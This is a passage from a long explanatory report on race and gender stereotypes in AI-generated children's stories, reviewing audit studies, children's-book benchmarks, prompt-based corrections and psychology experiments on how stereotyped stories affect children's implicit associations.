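Amari and Priya were exceptions to the general pattern. They appeared more often as star students than as struggling ones, although only PaLM 2 wrote them as stars. White girls did best in the classroom, where their share of the struggling roles was only a quarter of their share of the star roles. At work, White men tended to be in charge. Overall, minority characters were still mostly subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, race and gender, while White characters were mostly subordinate in one of 30.

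The wording of the prompts may have contributed. In the prompt for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", for example, "American" describes only the star. This could lead a model to write the other student as someone from abroad. In one story by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria in Spanish class even though she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her first language. In another, by PaLM 2, John helps his "new Indian employee, Priya" adjust to American work culture. This wording explains less about Jamal, since most people with that name in the Florida records are Black Americans.

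All five models are now obsolete, so a parent can't infer from these numbers what a current story generator will write. We would need newer evidence to know whether the problem persists.

### What recent models still do

The best evidence so far comes from *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt combined one of 79 characteristics, such as "Muslim", "retired" or "low income", with one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to a concert. Each model wrote 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, including English, Dutch, Arabic and Hindi, for a total of about 650,000. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.

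These prompts fix one characteristic of the main character and leave the model to choose the others, which is what the team wanted to observe. They also explicitly ask for a story that reveals the character's background, such as education, religion and housing. Few parents would write such a prompt, and it probably brings out associations that an ordinary bedtime story would leave unstated. The stories were about 200 words long and weren't meant for children.

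Three small AI models read every story and recorded the character's details. The team then looked for combinations that came up unusually often, using a measure called lift:

Lift = share with trait B among characters with trait A ÷ share with trait B among all characters

Suppose 5 percent of a model's characters work in the arts, but 20 percent of its non-binary characters do. The lift is 20 ÷ 5 = 4, so non-binary characters are four times as likely as the average character to work in the arts. The team kept only combinations with a lift of at least 2. Lift has the same weakness as the subordination ratio, since a rise from one story to four also gives a lift of 4, so combinations also had to pass statistical tests.

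Testing so many combinations produces false alarms. With the usual threshold of 5 percent, an analyst who checks 1,000 unrelated pairs will get about 50. Le Jeune's team used standard corrections that require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. After these corrections, they had 1,580 different associations.

Many of these associations are harmless, such as the link between being over 65 and being retired. To identify the harmful ones, the team recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom, about 90 percent of them White. About eight people rated each association on a five-point scale for whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype, and the team counted it as harmful if the median rating was 4 or higher. The raters saw a description of the association, for instance that characters with a certain religion are more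 often in a certain job, but did not see any stories.

By this standard, every model had harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and each also had roughly 200 benign ones. In all 23 models, non-binary characters were especially likely to work in the arts. In 12 of them, characters who worked in business, finance or law were especially likely to be Jewish. Only three models gave women a disproportionate share of administrative jobs. Most of the harmful associations involved a character's occupation, education, employment or income, so an audit that covered only gender and race would have missed many of them. Weissburg's team likewise found that income had more influence than gender on how models explained things to students.

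The count of 20 to 45 needs some interpretation because the ratings measure how British adults react to a description of a pattern, which is quite different from how a story affects a four-year-old. The harmful list includes the link between poor health and disability, which all 23 models made, and the link between unemployment and homelessness, which 15 made, but a story with either link may be sensible. The raters put the link between being a child and being homeless among the most benign, presumably because no such stereotype exists. Five models made that link, and a parent might well want to know about it.

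Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Giskard AI, which sells AI testing and so benefits if customers believe that existing tests miss things. The team published its stories, ratings and code, so others can check the work or repeat the ratings with different people.

### A near-perfect score on an older test

One existing test is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In a typical question, the text doesn't say which of two people did something, and the model should answer that it can't tell. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7 percent, but its stories contained more harmful associations than those of the other Claude models in the study.

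The two results are compatible. In BBQ, a model has to recognise that it lacks information, but when it writes a story, it has to invent that information. The stereotypes in the stories also lie in how often a type of character appears. One Jewish banker is an ordinary character, and a test that marks one answer at a time can't detect that a model creates too many of them.

More capable models didn't do better. Models that users rated more highly on a public leaderboard tended to have slightly more harmful associations (a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). The correlation is only borderline significant, but it gives no reason to expect that general progress will solve the problem. Between a fifth and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models (the paper gives both figures), so a company that switches to another supplier may get many of the same ones.

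The associations depended much more on the language. About half of the harmful associations a model made appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. English prompts produced characters who were Latin American immigrants with little education. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the team connects with developing countries. Other associations, such as the one between women and administrative work, appeared in all ten. Ouyang's team found similar unevenness in smaller models, so evidence for the limits of English-only testing now comes from two quite different studies. British raters may also miss a stereotype that is obvious in Kyiv or Cairo, so Le Jeune's team treats its counts as lower bounds.

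The researchers also asked the 23 models to rate the associations. The models' ratings correlated at 0.62 with the human ratings, but the models were too lenient on stereotypes about education, employment, income, age and religion, and slightly too strict on gender. Education, employment and income were also among the main sources of harmful associations in the stories, so if a company let a model check its own stories, the check would be weakest on some of the main sources of harm.

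### Asking for a story without stereotypes

Parents and app makers could try telling the model to avoid stereotypes. Le Jeune's team compared three versions of the prompt on a smaller set of stories. One had no instruction about fairness, one asked the model to focus on fairness and objectivity, and one asked for a story that does not "propagate or rely on stereotypes".

| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
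|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Focus on fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| Don't rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

The general appeal to fairness made no measurable difference. The explicit ban reduced the total by 17 percent, clearly more than chance would explain. It also reduced harmful associations by 14 percent, but there were so few of them that this drop was no longer significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper's main text overstates the evidence for this second reduction. Of the 94 harmful associations that appeared without any instruction, 64 remained under the ban, and 17 new ones appeared. Adding a line to the prompt is therefore an easy precaution, but it is a poor substitute for testing.

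### Female doctors and male carpenters

The stereotypes so far have mostly been familiar ones, but *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (Spillner, 2024) found that a model can also reverse them. In the study, GPT-3.5 wrote about a day in the life of people in 66 professions, half typically associated with men and half with women. Women made up 66 percent of the main characters, compared with about 50 percent if the model had copied those associations. They also made up 97 percent of the doctors and most of the astronauts, lawyers and research scientists.

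The reversal went in only one direction. Almost all the jobs associated with women had no male characters, so a boy who wanted to be a nurse or a florist would have found no male example. The jobs that changed were mainly prestigious ones, while carpenters, butchers and bartenders stayed male. Spillner hypothesises that post-training may have overcorrected for well-known criticisms, since the male doctor is a common example of a gender stereotype. A brief trial with requests for children's stories gave a similar result, which Spillner did not analyse further.

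Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story about someone in one of 106 occupations. In most models, between 65 and just over 80 percent of the main characters were women. But when the team ranked the occupations by their share of female characters, the order matched people's stereotypes. In all ten models it matched them better than it matched the American workforce, although only slightly for GPT-4o.

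An example shows how both can be true. Suppose people expect 90 percent of nurses and 20 percent of mechanics to be women, but in a model's stories women are 100 percent of nurses and 60 percent of mechanics. Both jobs now have more women than people expect, yet nursing is still the more female job. Someone counting female characters would see an improvement, while someone looking only at nurses would see a stronger stereotype, because no male nurses are left.

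Stories that are balanced on gender may also still be unbalanced on race. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a gap of about 2 percent between men and women in stories about people in 25 groups of occupations, but gaps of more than 10 percent once it took ethnicity into account.

### The default character in a children's story

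Jobs are convenient to study because researchers can compare them with labour statistics, but many bedtime stories don't mention any. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, used prompts closer to what a parent might ask for. They collected 148,082 simple stories from five models by asking for a story a child could understand. Some prompts included no other details, and others named one or more traits, such as caring or aggressive, that psychologists have found people associate with women or men.

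The team counted gendered words, including names, and calculated a gap:

Gap = male share of gendered words − female share of gendered words

When the prompt named no trait, GPT-4o's stories had a gender gap of 0.432, so about 72 percent of the gendered words were male. Three of the other four models had similar gaps. The fourth, a small DeepSeek model, had almost no gap, but human readers rated its stories the worst.

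Men's lead over women in the stories usually shrank when the prompt named a trait, and its size depended on the trait. For GPT-4o, the male share was about 15 percentage points higher with a trait associated with men than with one associated with women. The paper also reports that stories leaned further towards men with masculine traits than with no trait, but its tables are inconsistent on this point. For the largest DeepSeek model, the published averages could be right only if the few stories about neutral traits contained practically no male words.

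Counting words also doesn't identify which character has a trait, a limitation the team acknowledges. A story about an aggressive queen and her three patient brothers would count as mostly male and would seem to confirm a stereotype it actually breaks.

This study and the one by Chen's team both tested GPT-4o, with opposite results. It wrote mostly about women when the prompt named an occupation, but used mostly male words when the prompt asked for any simple story for a child. One study looked only at the main character's name and the other at every gendered word, so part of the contrast may come from supporting characters. The prompts probably matter too, since female characters were almost absent from the University of Washington's animal stories, which involve no human professions. An auditor who tested a bedtime-story app with prompts about doctors and lawyers could easily conclude that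 it favours female characters, even though the children who use it mostly hear about male ones.

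## How training data and attempted corrections shape the characters

Male characters outnumbered female ones in children's books long before language models existed, so a story generator that favours male characters may only be reproducing a pattern in its training data. This matters for the case for audits because a parent who gives up on a generator will probably go back to books, and the child benefits only if the books are less biased.

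### What the books already contain

*Gender in Twentieth-Century Children's Books* (2011), by the sociologist Janice McCabe and colleagues, is the largest count of American books, covering 5,618 from the whole century. Male characters had the central role 1.6 times as often as female ones and appeared in titles nearly twice as often. Child characters were the most evenly split and animals the least. The gap was wider from the 1930s to the 1960s than before or after. In Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011), co-author Daniel Tope links the later narrowing to the women's movement.

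For *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), Melanie Walsh, who later led the University of Washington's animal study, and journalists from the data-journalism site The Pudding read about 300 popular picture books with animals that talk, wear clothes or otherwise act like people. They chose the books with the most ratings on the review site Goodreads, about 30 per decade since 1950 plus some older ones. They judged gender only by the text, so a bear in a bow tie counted as male only if the text used a word such as "he" or "Mr." for it. Of the roughly 800 animals counted, 66.1 percent were male and 31.3 percent female. Among the 13 most common species, only birds, ducks and cats were more often female than male. Pigs have been female more often since around 2000, but the broad pattern has not changed over the decades.

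In *Why are all the bears boys?*, Walsh told Seattle's Child that authors usually think carefully about the gender of human characters but are less careful with animals. She also said the books hadn't felt so male-dominated when she read them one by one.

The best evidence on race comes from *What We Teach About Race and Gender* (Adukia, Eble and colleagues, 2021), which used software to analyse the text and pictures of 1,130 award-winning books. Its "mainstream" group consists of books honoured by the Newbery and Caldecott awards. Libraries lend these books about four times as often as other children's books. More than 90 percent of the famous people named in them were White, and about 90 percent were male. Girls and women appeared more often in the pictures than in the text, so some books seem to include them in the illustrations without giving them much to do in the story. Studies that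 analyse only the text of generated stories can't detect this gap.

The publisher's summary, *Children's books are still whiter and more male than US society* (2023), reports that 2 percent of the characters pictured in mainstream books were Black and 4 percent Latino, compared with 13.6 and 19 percent of the population. This is a little unfair, because it compares a century of books with today's population. When Adukia and colleagues compared each decade's books with that decade's census, they still found Black and Latino people underrepresented among the famous people named, but the gap for Black people had narrowed over the last three decades. The figures for pictures are also less certain than those for names, because the software learned to recognise race from photographs and most of the books have drawings.

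Schoolbooks and picture books have similar gaps. *Sexist textbooks* found gender stereotypes and too few female characters in 1,255 English-language textbooks from 34 countries, with more bias in poorer countries. *Gender Roles in Chinese Children's Picture Books* reports that female characters were less visible in central roles and had a narrower range of jobs. *Ethnic and Gender Representation in German, Italian and Dutch School Textbooks* (Jehle, van Veen and colleagues, 2025) found that ethnic minority characters were too rare overall but not among the main characters, although the study covers only six books.

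A model trained on stereotyped text will learn the stereotypes. Masoudian and colleagues found that the larger models in their study matched psychologists' findings about gender stereotypes more closely, which suggests that models that learn better also learn more of the stereotypes in their training text. Developers can also add distortions before post-training. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, the filters that select "high-quality" training text tend to favour what outsiders write about a group over what its own members write.

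### Seven animals and six models

*Neutrality Bites*, the University of Washington study, tests whether models go beyond the habits of human writers. Walsh, Imani Finkley and Yuanxi Li gave six models half a sentence in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives, and asked them to continue in up to three sentences. The team varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, and ran every combination 50 times, producing the 23,800 stories.

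Software then identified which pronouns referred to the animal. The animal was male in 40.6 percent of the stories and female in 2.2 percent, or 513 stories. In the other 57.2 percent, the model wrote "it" or repeated "the bear". The team checked 200 stories by hand and found that about one in five of those the software had labelled female were not, so the true female share may be lower.

The last column of the table leaves out the ungendered animals and gives the female share of the rest.

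| Writer | Ungendered | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People in the survey | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

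The survey in the bottom row comes from The Pudding, which asked 1,327 people to complete almost the same sentence. By the measure in the last column, the popular picture books score about 32 percent, the people 25 percent and the six models together 5 percent. For talking animals, the models are clearly worse than the books. Lucy and Bamman, by contrast, found GPT-3 about as stereotyped as the novels they compared it with. The books and models cannot be compared in this way on race, because Adukia's team counted faces and famous names, while Shieh's team inferred race from characters' first names.

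*Neutrality Bites* reports that models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but that figure covers all four destinations for models and only the river version for people. In the river version alone, the models were closer to five times less likely to write one, with 2.8 percent of their animals female and 31.6 percent male. They wrote nearly four fifths fewer female animals than people did, but only about a fifth fewer male ones.

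The survey respondents were readers of The Pudding who answered social media posts and emails offering a chance to win merchandise, so they were not a cross-section of the public or of parents. Of those who gave their gender, 578 were women, 413 men and 46 non-binary. The instructions said the study was about "predictive tendencies" to keep respondents from thinking about gender. Readers of a site like this may still write more heroines than most people would, which would exaggerate the gap between people and models. But the female share is even higher in the picture books, which are a separate benchmark.

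The animals' gender depended heavily on their species. Cats made up about half of the female animals, while only 8 of 3,400 bears were female. Birds, which are more often female than male in the picture books, had no gender in 96 percent of the models' stories. The destination and the temperature made little difference. Even in the kitchen, the most stereotypically feminine of the four places, only 1.8 percent of the animals were female.

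The prompt didn't mention children, and three sentences are short enough to write without pronouns. In a ten-page story, a model would probably need a pronoun for the bear. This study doesn't show which one it would choose, but Masoudian's team got male-dominated children's stories from GPT-4o, which is not encouraging.

### Is post-training to blame?

The team suspects that the results measured in *Neutrality Bites* arise because developers use neutrality as a safeguard, training models to avoid gender wherever a prompt leaves it open. Walsh called this explanation a hypothesis in the University of Washington's announcement.

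The main evidence is how much the models differ, even within one company. OpenAI's GPT-4o left 57 percent of its animals ungendered, but the newer GPT-5.1 left only 33 percent and made most of the rest male. Different post-training could explain this, but the team acknowledges that different training text or a different design could too. Seattle's Child suggests from the same numbers that bias may be getting worse over time, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

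Avoiding gender also can't fully explain the shortage of female characters. GPT-5.1 left fewer animals ungendered than people did, yet it wrote only about a seventh as many female ones. OLMo 3 avoided gender more than any other model, but the animals it did gender had nearly the same balance of male and female as people's. If avoiding gender removed female characters, these results should be reversed. Models may instead have two separate tendencies, avoiding gender and choosing "he" when a pronoun is needed, and companies may have changed the first without fixing the second.

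OLMo 3 also lets researchers observe post-training directly, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy of the model from every stage. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* compared four of these copies on 9,600 stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't state. OLMo 3's post-training had the usual two stages, which use sample answers and then comparisons between answers, and a third that uses tasks whose results a computer can check. Compared with the original model, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the original model chose a woman for a job half the time, odds 3.14 times as high would mean a woman about 76 percent of the time.

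The original model needed a different kind of prompt from the later copies, which may explain part of the first jump. This difference in prompts can't explain the further rise between the later stages, so post-training did change who appears in the stories. It didn't remove the stereotypes about which jobs are for women, which fits what Chen's team found in finished models.

The sample answers don't explain the change either. They contained only 7.7 percent more female than male words, and for most of the 15 occupations in the study they mentioned men more often than women. A developer who had counted these words would not have predicted the result, so checking training data can't replace checking the stories themselves.

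When the prompt stated the worker's gender, each of the three stages of post-training made stories about men clearly more varied. The first stage increased variety much less in stories about women, and the other two did not clearly increase it.

The two studies of OLMo 3 together show how narrow a correction can be. Post-training made the model's human workers more female, but the finished model still made only 3 percent of its animals female. Walsh's team had chosen animals partly because they expected that developers had probably worked on stories about doctors and flight attendants but not on stories about bears. This expectation is slightly at odds with their later suggestion that neutral animals are a deliberate safeguard, though both could be true if a rule that developers wrote with people in mind also affects animals.

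### Avoiding stereotypes by leaving a group out

Mistral's model wrote nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. It avoided the stereotype of the passive heroine by writing almost no heroines. A regulator who only asked companies to reduce stereotyped portrayals would have to accept this result. Worse, such a rule would reward companies for leaving a group out, which is probably easier than training a model to portray it well.

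Blodgett's definition of representational harm already includes failing to recognise that a group exists. A rule based on this definition would require companies to report how often each group appears, as well as how the stories describe it. Whoever designs the audit will also have to decide how to score the ungendered stories.

A child can imagine an ungendered rabbit as a girl or a boy, and some authors choose animals for that reason. Walsh's team supports gender-neutral language in general, but they argue that it doesn't work as inclusion here, because the male characters stay while the female ones disappear. The neutral language didn't make room for non-binary characters either. The University of Washington notes that "they" referred to a single animal only twice in all the stories, while about 3 percent of the people in the survey used it. The usual word was "it", which can make a character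 seem more like an object.

Someone reading a story aloud may give a gender to an animal that the text leaves ungendered. The Pudding cites a 1987 study, with a title beginning "The Three Bears Are All Boys", of how mothers label gender-neutral picture-book characters.

### Giving a model its own explanation

Some researchers have tried to restore the balance with better prompts. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* tested a method with three steps:

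1. Ask the model for 24 short stories about people in one field of work, and count the characters by gender and ethnicity.
2. Show the model these counts and ask it to explain them.
3. Ask for 24 new stories with equal shares, and include the explanation in the prompt.

The team tried this for 25 fields with three models and compared it with a simpler prompt that asked only for an "equal and balanced proportion" of ethnicities and genders. The table shows how many fields ended up with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

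| Model | No instruction | Request for balance | Request plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

The explanation helped Claude, but Llama did better with the simple request, and GPT-4 Turbo ended up worse than with no instruction at all.

There was more room to improve on ethnicity, since the models were already close to balanced on gender overall. The team measured ethnic balance with the total variation distance, which adds up how far each group's share is from its target and halves the result:

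Distance = ½ × the sum of |actual share − target share| over all groups

The target was 25 percent for each of four broad groups, and the distance from the target is the share of characters that would have to change group to reach it. If the actual shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the distance is ½ × (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) = 20 percent. For GPT-4 Turbo, the distance fell slightly, from 23.5 percent with no instruction to 20.3 percent with the explanation.

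The results were better for combinations of gender and ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. With the simple request, Claude's most common combination appeared at 1.8 times its target and its rarest at 0.5 times. With the explanation, those figures narrowed to 1.3 and 0.7. Llama improved by a similar amount and GPT-4 Turbo by less. But unlike the simple request, the prompt with the explanation also asked for equal numbers of women and men within each ethnicity, and that phrase alone could have produced much of the gain.

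The method can work even if the explanations are false. The team treats them as texts that may be useful in a prompt, not as a record of what happened inside the model.

For bedtime stories, the bigger obstacle is that the method works on batches. A model told to balance its characters can do so across 24 stories written at once, but a parent asks for one story, and the model has no access to the stories it wrote for other families. It would be simpler for the product to choose the hero's gender at random before it sends the prompt, whenever the parent hasn't specified one. The Le Jeune team's instruction to avoid stereotypes worked on single stories, but it removed only 17 percent of the associations.

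### Choosing the target

All these corrections need a target. The study of explanations used equal shares, partly to make underrepresented groups more visible. Adukia's team compared books with the population, and the study of OLMo 3 used American labour statistics. Another option is to let users decide.

As with gender, the choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion about ethnicity. Suppose a model's characters matched the American population, about 59 percent White, 19 percent Hispanic, 14 percent Black and 7 percent Asian or Pacific Islander. Their distance from an equal split among the four groups would be about 35 percent, much worse than GPT-4 Turbo's 23.5 percent without correction.

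A company can look up real-world shares, so it doesn't have to defend them as its own invention. But using them would keep most fictional nurses female, because most real nurses are, and would make characters from small groups very rare. Native Americans are about 1.3 percent of the American population, so a child who heard a new story every night would meet a Native American hero about five times a year. Equal shares avoid this, but they depend on how someone defines the groups. The study of explanations put Korean, Indian and Middle Eastern characters into one group, which could reach its 25 percent without any Middle Eastern characters.

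Letting parents choose the characters accommodates families that want different things, but it would probably narrow what children hear. Adukia and colleagues found that people tend to buy books about characters like themselves, and that men buy books with fewer female characters than women do. The company would also still have to choose a default for parents who type only "a story about a bear".

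Publishers have an economic reason to publish for the majority, since a book is expensive to produce and has to find enough buyers. Books honoured for portraying a particular group sold for $9.34 on average, compared with $7.66 for mainstream books. This reason doesn't apply to story generators, because a story about a girl bear costs no more to generate than one about a boy bear.

Adukia calls the right level of representation "a philosophical question" in *Children's books are still whiter and more male than US society*. For race and ethnicity, a company should at least publish the level it aims for. The target is easier to choose for the gender of talking animals. About half of real bears are female, so equal representation and matching the real world give the same target, which all six models miss by a wide margin.

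## What stereotyped stories do to the children who read them

Researchers who study AI-generated stories usually assume that the stereotypes in them affect children. Testing this means giving children stories and seeing what changes. Psychologists have done this with short stories they wrote themselves, and the results are more mixed than the introductions to AI papers suggest.

A stereotyped story could affect a child in at least four ways. She might learn from many examples who usually does what, or she might identify with one character and copy her. If she never meets a character like herself, she might conclude that adventures are for other people. A story might also remind her of a stereotype just before a test and lower her score, an effect psychologists call stereotype threat.

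### What children believe before they can read

In *What might books be teaching young children about gender?*, Lewis, Borkenhagen and colleagues summarise research in which girls of 24 months and boys of 31 months already knew that people link vacuuming with women and building with men. By five, children apply many gender stereotypes to themselves and others, some of them obviously wrong.

Beliefs about intelligence seem to come slightly later. Bian, Leslie and Cimpian found in *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability emerge early and influence children's interests* (2017) that six-year-old girls were less likely than boys to think of their own gender as "really, really smart", while five-year-olds showed no such difference. The study did not establish where the belief comes from. Books are only one of many possible sources, since many children also get new teachers, new friends and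 their first marks around six.

Lewis and colleagues studied that source directly, in 247 popular books for children up to five. They trained a program on only these books to learn which words occur in similar contexts. It linked women with family, language and art, and men with careers and maths, more strongly than the same program did after training on adult fiction. The team says it is an open question whether children pick up these associations from the books too. Most of the study's measures also rely on how adults judge words, and a four-year-old may not think of "axe" as masculine.

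The team also estimated which children hear which books by counting words like "son" and "niece" in Amazon reviews. Books with more female characters went more often to girls (correlation 0.53). This makes surveys of children hard to interpret. If girls who hear many princess stories also hold more stereotypes, the stories may have caused the stereotypes, or the girls may have asked for princess stories because they already held them. Research on television has the same problem. Children who watch more stereotyped programmes tend to have more traditional views about gender, but they also tend to have parents who let them watch those programmes.

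### Two short stories about maths and reading

*Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by assigning stories to children at random. At a science centre in the Pacific Northwest, research assistants read two short stories aloud to each of 336 children aged 6 to 11. Each story followed a boy and a girl into adulthood. In the stereotyped version, the boys liked maths, did well at it and went into jobs such as maths professor, while the girls preferred reading and went into jobs such as writer. In the counter-stereotyped version, the team swapped the boys and girls and left the rest of the text unchanged. A control group heard about swimming and tennis instead.

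Afterwards the children took a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort things into categories. A child uses two buttons to sort pictures of boys and girls and spoken words about maths and reading. In one round, boys share a button with maths and girls share one with reading. In another round, the pairs are swapped. Children who are faster in the stereotyped round get a positive score, which psychologists interpret as an automatic association. A score of zero means no association in either direction.

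| Stories | Children with usable scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 100 | 0.20 |
| Swimming and tennis | 115 | 0.10 |
| Counter-stereotyped | 103 | 0.02 |

To compare such results across studies, psychologists divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

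The standard deviation was about 0.37, so the two groups that heard about maths and reading differed by d = (0.20 − 0.02) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.49. This is a moderate difference, but surprisingly large for two very short stories. If we picked one child at random from each group, the child who heard the stereotyped stories would have the higher score about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the stories had no effect.

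The comparison with the control group matters more for story generators, because it indicates whether stereotyped stories make children's stereotypes stronger than they would otherwise be. Scores were higher after the stereotyped stories than in the control group (d = 0.30). This result is less secure, because the team tested the control group a few months later, so children were not randomly assigned to it, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Scores after the counter-stereotyped stories were lower than in the control group, but not significantly.

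Boys and girls reacted in much the same way. The effect was clear in children under about nine but not in older ones. That pattern would be worrying for bedtime stories, but a direct test didn't establish that the age groups differed. The experiment also included no children under six, although many children who hear bedtime stories are younger than that.

### How far the result goes

A child's score on this kind of test may not match their beliefs or choices. A child may press a button slightly faster and still say that girls are good at maths, or sign up for the maths club. Psychologists still disagree about how closely such scores relate to behaviour. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), researchers on opposite sides of this debate jointly studied how similar measures relate to discrimination by White Americans. They concluded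 that their results allow both optimistic and pessimistic readings.

The score is also relative, so it rises whether a child links maths more strongly with boys or reading more strongly with girls. Because the experiment can't separate these effects, the children harmed might be boys who could have become keen readers.

We also don't know how long the effect lasted, because Block's team tested the children once, right after the stories. The team notes that many methods of reducing adults' automatic racial bias work at first but wear off within 24 hours. In children, stories about admirable Black people still had a measurable effect on racial bias after an hour.

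The result may also be smaller than it looks. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports on a large set of repeated studies, using the correlation r as a common scale. The median effect was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 when other researchers repeated them. For two groups of similar size, d converts to this scale as follows:

r = d ÷ √(d² + 4)

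Block's main difference of d = 0.49 converts to r = 0.24, almost exactly the median for an original study. If it shrank as much as the median did, d would fall to about 0.2. This is only a rule of thumb. Block's main comparison may hold up better because it is statistically stronger than many published results, but the comparison with the control group does not have that advantage.

Block and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with children. Galdi and colleagues had six-year-olds colour a picture in which a girl solved a maths problem and a boy failed, or one with the roles reversed. Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether short stories could change children's racial bias. The table shows how each kind of content changed the children's automatic associations compared with neutral material.

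| Experiment | Stereotyped content | Counter-stereotyped content |
|---|---|---|
| Block and colleagues, gender and maths | Stronger stereotypes | No clear change |
| Galdi and colleagues, gender and maths | No clear change | Weaker stereotypes, in girls only |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, race | No increase in bias | Less bias, mainly from about age nine |

All three studies found that what children see or hear can change these associations, but their results differ on which content changes them. Only Block's team found that stereotyped content made the associations more stereotyped, which is the finding most important to the case for audits. The other two studies better support adding girls who like maths than removing boys who do. A larger experiment with a randomly assigned control group could resolve the difference fairly cheaply.

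The stories in Block's experiment were also much more one-sided than most generated ones, so its results can't be used to judge the effect of milder stereotypes. In the stereotyped version, every boy loved maths and every girl preferred reading, and these preferences lasted for life. In the stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected, the gap between sons and daughters was less than one word per story in each of the main categories.

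### Learning from repeated examples

The most intuitive way stories could teach children stereotypes is through gradual learning. *Boys Write About Boys* (2019), a study of gender in what children read, points out that children hear vast amounts of written language before they can read, much of it about things outside their everyday lives. If the explorer is a boy in nearly all the stories a child hears, she might infer that explorers are boys, much as she infers from picture books that cows live on farms.

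Children respond differently to a general statement about a group than to a statement about one member. Lewis and colleagues cite an experiment by Cimpian and Markman in which children heard about an unfamiliar game. The children were more likely to associate the game with girls when an adult said that girls are good at it than when the adult said that there is a girl who is good at it. Stories are mostly about a particular girl or bear, so each one probably teaches children less about the group than a general statement would.

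The evidence on repetition is mixed. Block and colleagues cite studies in which children quickly formed attitudes to invented groups, such as people with square or long faces. In one, children came to associate a group with a trait after the two had briefly appeared together several times. Another, by Charlesworth, Kurdi and Banaji, is subtitled "Evaluative statements succeed, repeated pairings fail". A skew in a large collection of stories is closer to a repeated pairing than to a statement, so it's uncertain how much of it children absorb.

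Many parents request stories with a moral, and a model might end one by saying that girls are as good as boys at maths. Chestnut and Markman (2018) found that this sentence implies that boys are probably better, since it makes boys the standard. A story about a girl who simply enjoys maths avoids the problem.

Lewis and colleagues give reasons why books could still be influential. The patterns are implicit, so a parent may not notice them and has nothing specific to contradict. A parent who reads the story aloud may also seem to agree with it. Both reasons apply to generated stories, although a talking toy doesn't have a parent's authority. But Lewis and colleagues also note that reviews have found only small effects of shared reading on language and literacy, which parents actively try to teach. It would be odd if a faint, unintended pattern had a much larger effect.

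### Identifying with a character

A stereotype about girls might harm a particular girl only once she applies it to herself. According to a psychological theory called balanced identity, if a girl thinks of herself as a girl and comes to see maths as something for boys, she should like maths less, because those two ideas together conflict with liking it.

Block and colleagues tested whether the stories changed how children saw themselves in relation to maths. They gave the children a second sorting task, with words like "me" and "they" in place of the pictures of boys and girls, and asked how much they liked maths and how good they were at it. The stories had no clear effect on either measure. Girls with a stronger stereotype linked maths with themselves slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.15 and could easily be due to chance.

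This null result offers limited reassurance. The families had chosen to visit a science centre, and both the girls and the boys already identified more with maths than with reading. Two short stories may also be too little to change how children see themselves. Block's team suggests that the link between stereotypes and self-image gets stronger in adolescence, and that stories might need to be more relevant to the child to affect self-image.

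Personalised story generators provide this relevance by letting a parent make the child the hero, with her own name, her own dog and a drawing that looks like her. If relevance increases the effect, a story in which Emma herself stays behind to comfort the dragon could influence her more than a printed book about somebody else. A story in which she flies the rocket could also help her more. Both are guesses for now, since Block's stories were about strangers whom the children had to imagine knowing.

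The better-supported difference in generated stories may be that those for boys contain less warmth, but no experiment described here tested how this affects children. Researchers have concentrated on girls and maths because women are scarce in some technical professions. Findings about maths cannot show whether boys become less caring when their heroes are less caring.

### Seeing no one like oneself

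All the stories that Block's team wrote had one boy and one girl, so they can show what happens when the girl has a stereotyped role, but not what happens when there is no girl, as in most of the University of Washington's animal stories. Research using stories about admirable Black people tested how such characters change children's attitudes towards Black people, not how a Black child feels when those characters are missing.

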